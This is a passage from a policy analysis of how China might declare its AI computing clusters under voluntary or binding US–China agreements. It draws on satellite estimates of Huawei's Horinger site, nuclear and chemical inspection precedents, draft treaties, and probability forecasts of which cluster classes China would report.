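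The type, size and number of a building's cooling units limit how much heat it can shed, and therefore how much power its computers can use. The calculated total for the four buildings was 286 megawatts. Satellite images also showed which buildings were running. One had water vapour above its cooling towers. At others, the spinning fans produced coloured ghost images, because a satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments and the blades move in between.

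Three buildings were running by August 2026. Epoch AI assumed that about 76% of their rack space was occupied, the rate reported for the wider Horinger area, which gave 170 megawatts in use. It also assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling four months before that building opened. From these assumptions, it estimated that the buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

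The images are strong evidence that a large AI data centre exists at Horinger, and of roughly when each building started up. They are much weaker evidence of how much computing capacity it contains, since the top of the estimated range is almost four times the bottom. The images also can't identify the chips. If the same buildings were filled with B200s, 170 megawatts could power more than 200,000 H100-equivalents, well above the range.

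Adding up the estimates for many sites would cancel some of these errors, but not errors that the sites share. If the assumed speed of a 910C is 20% too high, the estimate for every site that uses the chip will also be too high.

Horinger was also an easy case because officials held a ceremony when work began in October 2023 and Huawei published documents about its servers. Cottier and Bye say a broad search of China's major hubs found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. That search is useful evidence about big campuses in known places, but weaker evidence about a smaller building on a military base or chips spread among ordinary data centres, although spreading chips out would also make them worse for training. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the data on verified Chinese AI systems as a lower bound because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure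 is opaque.

Even so, a cluster as large as Horinger would be hard to hide for years. If China left a cluster that size off its list, foreign analysts would have a fair chance of noticing the building but much less chance of proving what was in it.

### From suspicion to inspection

The IAEA has long judged whether countries' nuclear declarations are complete. Its analysts check whether nuclear accounts and inspection results are consistent with satellite images, trade data, scientific papers and information from other governments. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single batch, but the agency's samples indicated several batches. The agency asked to visit two undeclared sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

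The agency didn't know how much plutonium was missing, but it had good evidence that the declaration was wrong. AI inspectors would have no equivalent of those samples, because a calculation leaves no residue on a chip, but they could combine weak clues. A shortfall of 300,000 chips in the balance would prove nothing by itself. It would look more serious if images showed an undeclared building with 150 megawatts of cooling and an engineer had described a cluster there. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, China has never had to accept this kind of judgement on its own nuclear programme.

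A challenge inspection could establish what is in the building. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW's executive council can block a request only by a three-quarters majority vote within 12 hours. The accused country can't simply refuse, but it can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before letting them inside the site's perimeter.

That delay would matter less for a large cluster than for a chemical laboratory. Nobody could remove 100,000 chips, along with their racks, power equipment and cooling, in four and a half days without being seen. But an operator could delete the records of what the chips had been doing in minutes, and the convention lets a country protect its secrets by covering equipment and logging off computers. A challenge inspection on the chemical model could therefore show that an undeclared cluster existed, but might reveal very little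 about its use.

Counting the chips would also require care. After the audit failed to account for about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips, Nvidia visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many were there. According to Grunewald, two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia struggled to count its own chips at a customer's sites, foreign inspectors in a hostile country could find it even harder.

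No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection from 1997 through the end of 2024. A request is a public accusation, it may reveal what the accuser's spies know, and the accused country can respond with a request of its own. The accuser may also be wrong, as the United States was about the Yinhe. China declared its army laboratory while other members could request a challenge inspection, but nobody can tell whether that influenced its decision.

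An AI agreement could make such visits routine by giving each side a fixed number a year, to any site large enough to hold a major cluster. Requesting a visit would then be less of an accusation. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume a violation if a country refused to cooperate, which would give it more reason to let them in. But the United States would have to open its own sites on the same terms, including data centres that serve the Pentagon.

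## A forecast for each class of computing capacity

China's reporting would depend on what an agreement required. No government has published a draft agreement on computing capacity, so the nearest guides are drafts by researchers.

### Three possible designs

In a voluntary design, each government would report whatever it chose, as governments do to the UN arms register. In a civilian-only design, a treaty would require each government to list every large civilian cluster, but would exempt military ones and give foreign inspectors no role. In an all-clusters design, the treaty would also require governments to list military clusters, and inspectors could visit declared sites and suspected undeclared ones.

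Voluntary reports are the easiest to agree on. They would suit the "AI safety in parallel" that Sheehan (2026) argues for in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* and calls modest and pragmatic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sketches a more detailed, hypothetical path. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. The path starts with limited declarations about chips. Washington and Beijing would then exchange confidential annual disclosures about their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of data centres. But the MIRI researchers doubt that voluntary reporting could give either country enough assurance, because each would assume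 that the other was hiding chips.

Most researchers who have written detailed proposals want something closer to the all-clusters design. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of these proposals. Seven include a register of chip locations, six include challenge inspections and five include reports on how owners use their computing. The comparison covers only technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems that would probably dominate any negotiation.

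In the forecasts below, a "large" cluster has more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that this is about the smallest size satellites can reliably detect. The MIRI researchers think intelligence services could probably find clusters this large, but are unsure whether they could find clusters of 1,000 chips.

A threshold would have to fall over time to keep covering the same AI abilities. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, negotiators would have to lower a threshold of 10,000 to about 1,100 within two years. The agreement would then cover clusters that satellites might miss, and China could omit them with less risk of being caught.

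### What draft agreements say about military clusters

MIRI's draft, published in November 2025, goes far beyond a declaration because it would ban large training runs. Each country would have to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days of the draft taking effect, listing each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, any available serial numbers and the connections between the chips. Governments would update the register every 90 days. The threshold is so low that a cluster of the sixteen H100s the PLA laboratory wanted in 2025 would have been only just exempt.

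The draft requires military clusters to be registered but allows lighter monitoring of them. Monitoring at sensitive sites might rely more on automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access. The MIRI researchers acknowledge that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, and that different treatment could look unfair. They still think checks are needed to confirm that no prohibited work is done at these sites.

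Its challenge inspections would give a country 24 hours to open a suspected site, much less time than the chemical convention allows. But every inspection would need the consent of an executive council whose only initial members are the United States and China, so China could veto an inspection of its own site. It can't do that alone under the chemical convention.

Beijing might worry more about the draft's last-resort provision, which lets a member sabotage or destroy another country's AI hardware if the member has credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence. A potential attacker could use the register to locate that hardware. Chinese strategists who defend secrecy about missile sites would probably object to the register for the same reason. Hiding a cluster would also be dangerous, because other members could take its discovery as evidence of such a project.

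*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, assumes that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty might have to cover it. The report suggests research on data centres in containers, which an army could move to undisclosed places while some form of monitoring continued. If that worked, China could declare how much military computing capacity it had without revealing where it was. The report also advises governments to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced weapons, so that inspectors could visit without seeing it.

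Harack and colleagues also describe cryptographic commitments, short strings of characters that fix the contents of a file without revealing them. They propose using these to check computations, but China could also use them to declare its military clusters. It would give the United States one string for each cluster and keep the entries themselves secret. If the United States later found a suspicious building, it could ask China to reveal the matching entry and use the string to check that China had written it in advance. If China had no entry for the building, the declaration was incomplete. The strings wouldn't help anyone find the building.

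Counting chips is easier than checking what they do. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could start counting chips at declared data centres immediately if governments let them in. The Oxford report finds that nobody can yet reliably verify rules about the computations inside data centres, but that five years of serious effort could make this possible. It predicts only limited verification of AI in weapons, even after five years.

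Some researchers want an agreement aimed directly at armed forces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a system to monitor the computing that participating countries use to develop military AI. Its argument depends on the hypothesis that more computing raises specific risks more predictably in military AI than in AI generally. If research didn't support that hypothesis, the case for counting military chips would be weaker.

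Leaving out military systems would make verification less demanding. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that checks would have to withstand determined cheating, especially if the rules had no military exemption and a cheater could gain a strategic advantage. This is a reason to start with a civilian-only agreement, even though that agreement would leave out the clusters that governments may fear most.

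### Would the United States accept the same duty?

The United States has declared very sensitive military sites before. Under the 1991 START treaty, Washington and Moscow exchanged the coordinates of their declared strategic weapons in a classified annex and carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years. Neither government had to publish the locations, and each received the same kind of information it gave. A register of AI clusters could work the same way.

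But START covered weapons that both countries had spent decades photographing from space. A classified data centre looks much like a commercial one, so declaring it would reveal more than declaring a weapon did. Some military work also runs in the large cloud companies' data centres. Washington might agree to list those buildings by size, as long as it didn't have to say which ones served the Pentagon or an intelligence agency.

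American politicians also doubt that China would comply. When an interviewer asked whether the United States might pause advanced AI development if the risks became intolerable, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes his answer as an example of how hard it is for rivals to trust each other's promises. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that critics think Beijing has long been deceptive in arms control and would use AI talks to complain about export controls.

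The United States has so far preferred looser rules for military AI. It led a political declaration on responsible military use, which 55 countries have endorsed, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025). The declaration covers how armed forces use AI but not how much computing they own. Camp and Bachman, of Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the US nuclear weapons agency, recommend an official dialogue with China on military AI. Early in Trump's second term, they also thought the administration might prefer to avoid multilateral agreements.

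There is perhaps a 10% chance that Washington would accept a binding duty to list its classified clusters site by site, with foreign inspections. Confidence in this estimate is only medium, because START shows that it could happen. Both governments would find it easier to accept a classified national figure for military capacity, with no addresses.

The most likely binding agreement would therefore exempt military clusters on both sides. That exemption could grow. If a company transferred a cluster of 50,000 chips to a subsidiary that did defence work, the cluster could disappear from the list without anyone breaking the agreement. Negotiators could limit this by capping each country's exempt capacity at, say, 20,000 H100-equivalents, but inspectors would then have to check that neither country exceeded the cap.

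### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule can weigh the three explanations of China's record. It multiplies the starting probability of each explanation by the probability of what happened if that explanation were true, then scales the results to add up to 100%.

The calculation below starts with equal odds. Its inputs are judgements, not measurements, so the results are only illustrative.

| What happened | Civil–military | Obligation | Strategic-value |
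|---|---|---|---|
| China admitted its former chemical weapons programme | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| China omitted its alleged biological programme | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| China stopped reporting civil plutonium | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Product of the three | 0.016 | 0.315 | 0.280 |
| Share of the total | 3% | 52% | 46% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

The civil–military explanation does badly because it predicted that China would hide a weapons programme it admitted and keep reporting civilian material it stopped reporting. The biological case has the most disputed facts, but it hardly affects the result because all three explanations predicted the omission. If the programme never existed and the case is dropped, the shares remain almost the same.

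Changing one estimate can reverse the order of the two leading explanations. China reported its plutonium for years under the same non-binding rule before it stopped, and the obligation explanation doesn't account for that change. If the probability of the plutonium lapse under that explanation is therefore lowered from 0.5 to 0.3, the explanation's share falls to 39% and the strategic-value explanation leads with 58%.

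The civil–military explanation may also fit two of the cases better than first assumed. Beijing may have stopped regarding its abandoned chemical plants as military, and it may still regard plutonium from a former weapons site as military. Raising the probability of the chemical admission under this explanation to 0.5, and that of the plutonium lapse to 0.4, increases the explanation's share from 3% to 21%.

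These shares also overstate how well the leading explanations have done, because people devised those explanations after seeing the cases. Anyone who knows that China stopped reporting plutonium can devise an explanation that makes this look likely, but predicting it in 2016 would have been much more impressive. The person choosing the probabilities also knows what happened, and may unknowingly set them too high for a favoured explanation. And the calculation divides all the credit among three explanations, although none of them accounts for China's departure from the arms register over Taiwan.

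One rough correction is to move every probability in the table halfway towards 0.5, so that each case counts for less. The civil–military explanation still has the smallest share, but at 14% it is no longer negligible. Obligation has 44% and strategic value 41%.

We can use the shares to forecast whether China would list a private company's large training cluster under a binding rule without inspections. Suppose the chance is 90% if the civil–military explanation is right, 65% if the obligation explanation is, and 25% if the strategic-value explanation is. Weighting these by the original shares gives 47%. If inspections raised the 65% to 85%, the result would be 58%.

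Under all the variations above, the forecast stays between 43% and 55% without inspections and between 51% and 64% with them. It changes less than the ranking of the explanations does, but only because it averages over them. It also depends on the 90%, 65% and 25% estimates, which are guesses too.

### What China would probably report

Each site forecast in the table is the probability that China's first declaration would list at least 90% of the large clusters in a class, with their locations and capacities. A cluster that fits several classes counts only in the lowest of them. The forecasts assume that China has joined the agreement. China is much less likely to join an all-clusters agreement than a voluntary one, and a Chinese government that did join would probably be more worried about AI, or more trusting of Washington, than today's government is.

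Confidence describes how far new evidence could move a forecast. It is high if a change of more than 10 percentage points would be surprising, medium if a change of more than about 20 points would be, and low if the forecast could easily move more than that.

| What China would report | Voluntary | Binding, civilian-only | Binding, all clusters, inspected | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National civilian total | 90% | 95% | 95% | High |
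| Public network centres, by site | 35% | 85% | 90% | Medium |
| State supercomputers, by site | 25% | 60% | 75% | Medium |
| Company training clusters, by site | 10% | 50% | 60% | High if voluntary, otherwise low |
| Clusters with restricted chips, by site | 3% | 15% | 35% | High if voluntary, otherwise low |
| Military clusters, by site | 2% | Exempt | 35% | High if voluntary, otherwise low |
| National military total | 3% | Exempt | 45% | High if voluntary, otherwise low |

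China would almost certainly report a national civilian total, because it already publishes one and the figure shows rapid growth, so reporting it would be weak evidence of openness. Outside estimates are also too uncertain to check the total closely.

A national total is more useful alongside a list of sites. Suppose China reported a total of 2.6 million H100-equivalents, listed large clusters that added up to 1.7 million, and said smaller sites held 0.5 million. Inspectors could ask about the remaining 0.4 million. China could avoid the question by lowering the total, but it would then have to explain why it had revised the published figure downward.

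Public network centres are the class China is most likely to report site by site. Officials already collect data on many of them, and operators want customers to know about them. The forecast for voluntary reporting is still only 35%, because Beijing now publishes totals without a list of sites and would probably continue to do so if it had the choice. A binding rule would remove that choice, though officials might still miss some centres by mistake, probably no more than a tenth of the large ones.

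State supercomputers are harder to predict, because China has sometimes hidden them and sometimes shown them off. If reporting were voluntary, it would probably list a record-breaking machine and leave out others, as it did when it entered LineShine in the TOP500 ranking. A binding rule would probably lead it to declare more of them, especially at centres that the United States has already blacklisted. But under a civilian-only agreement, Beijing could call a machine military because it also ran weapons simulations. LineShine might also fall just below a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents, judging by its score on the lower-precision test.

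Under a binding rule, the calculation above gives a roughly 50% chance that China would declare company training clusters if there were no inspections, and 60% if there were. These clusters are civilian, which makes declaration more likely, but they may also be the most valuable computers in the country. A confidential declaration would protect companies from competitors, though not from the US government. Under a voluntary agreement, a company with Chinese-made chips, such as Huawei, might welcome the publicity, but it is very unlikely that nearly all the others would.

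Among civilian sites, China is least likely to declare clusters with restricted chips, because their entries could expose smugglers and bring sanctions on the owners. The serial numbers in MIRI's register would increase that risk, because they could help investigators trace a chip back to its first buyer. Udinmwen reports that Washington was strengthening a ban on Chinese companies in late November 2026, so Chinese owners have little reason to expect leniency. Inspections would help only if inspectors could find the undeclared sites.

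The MIRI draft would also weaken this motive. Its presumption of approval for AI chip sales between members would give Chinese companies less need for smugglers in future. Owners could still fear punishment for past purchases. If Washington promised not to use the declarations to enforce export controls, the 15% and 35% forecasts could reasonably double.

The forecast for military clusters applies only if China has one above the threshold. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably didn't exist anywhere. If they were right, China could truthfully list none. If China does have such a cluster, its chemical declarations are the best reason to expect China to list it under a binding and inspected rule. But a large military cluster would be far more valuable than anything in those declarations. The 35% estimate reflects both considerations. China is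 somewhat more likely to report a national military total because it gives no addresses.

If China reported more under the all-clusters design, it would be hard to tell why, because that design adds both military coverage and inspections, and a Chinese government willing to join it would already be unusual. A fairer test would start with a binding civilian-only agreement and add inspections later, without changing which clusters it covered. If the number of company clusters on China's list rose sharply before the first inspections, and new construction couldn't explain the rise, that would be good evidence that inspections matter.

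### Early signs

Several events could test these forecasts before China files any declaration. They differ in strength, and none would settle the question alone.

| Early sign | Effect on the forecasts |
|---|---|
| Officials stop publishing total or monitored capacity for two quarters in a row after talks begin | Cut the forecast for public network centres sharply |
| China gives the United States a trial list of sites, even a short one | Raise the voluntary forecast for public network centres |
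| Beijing orders private companies to report the clusters they keep for their own use | Raise the binding forecasts for company clusters |
| China enters several previously unlisted machines in the TOP500 ranking | Raise the forecasts for state supercomputers |
| Washington promises not to use declarations to enforce export controls | Raise the forecasts for restricted chips |
| China offers a figure for military capacity, or accepts visits to military sites | Raise the military forecasts substantially |
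| China demands a military exemption that the United States doesn't want | Cut the military forecasts |

The existing talks offer weaker clues. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the September agreement covered faster work on military crisis communications as well as the channel for AI incidents. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the next exchange in the new AI dialogue was due by November. Regular meetings would show that both governments value the talks, but they could meet for years without discussing computing capacity. A Chinese alert that named a company and described the computers involved would be stronger evidence, because Beijing would have voluntarily reported something embarrassing about a civilian site.

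The people China sends to these talks may also matter. Foreign ministry officials, not technical experts, led its delegation to the 2024 talks in Geneva, according to ChinaFile. If officials from the industry ministry or the National Data Administration joined, they could explain China's figures and organise a declaration. Their presence would suggest that Beijing was taking the subject seriously, but it would be weak evidence about military clusters, which those officials probably don't monitor.

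Technical cooperation could provide another sign. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published in November 2026, Shih, Song and their Chinese and Western colleagues say that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and work with public authorities and industry. If a Chinese ministry let foreign researchers test a chip count at even one working data centre, the forecasts for inspected declarations should rise. A test at a university would be much weaker evidence, because it might not need approval from the officials who would later have to open company or military sites.

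Huawei's site at Horinger would provide a quick test of these forecasts once China filed a declaration. The site is far above the threshold, and foreign analysts have already studied it from space, so omitting it would hide almost nothing. If China still left it off a binding list, the forecasts for less visible company clusters would have been much too high. If China included it, those forecasts should rise only slightly, because listing it would reveal little that outsiders didn't already know.
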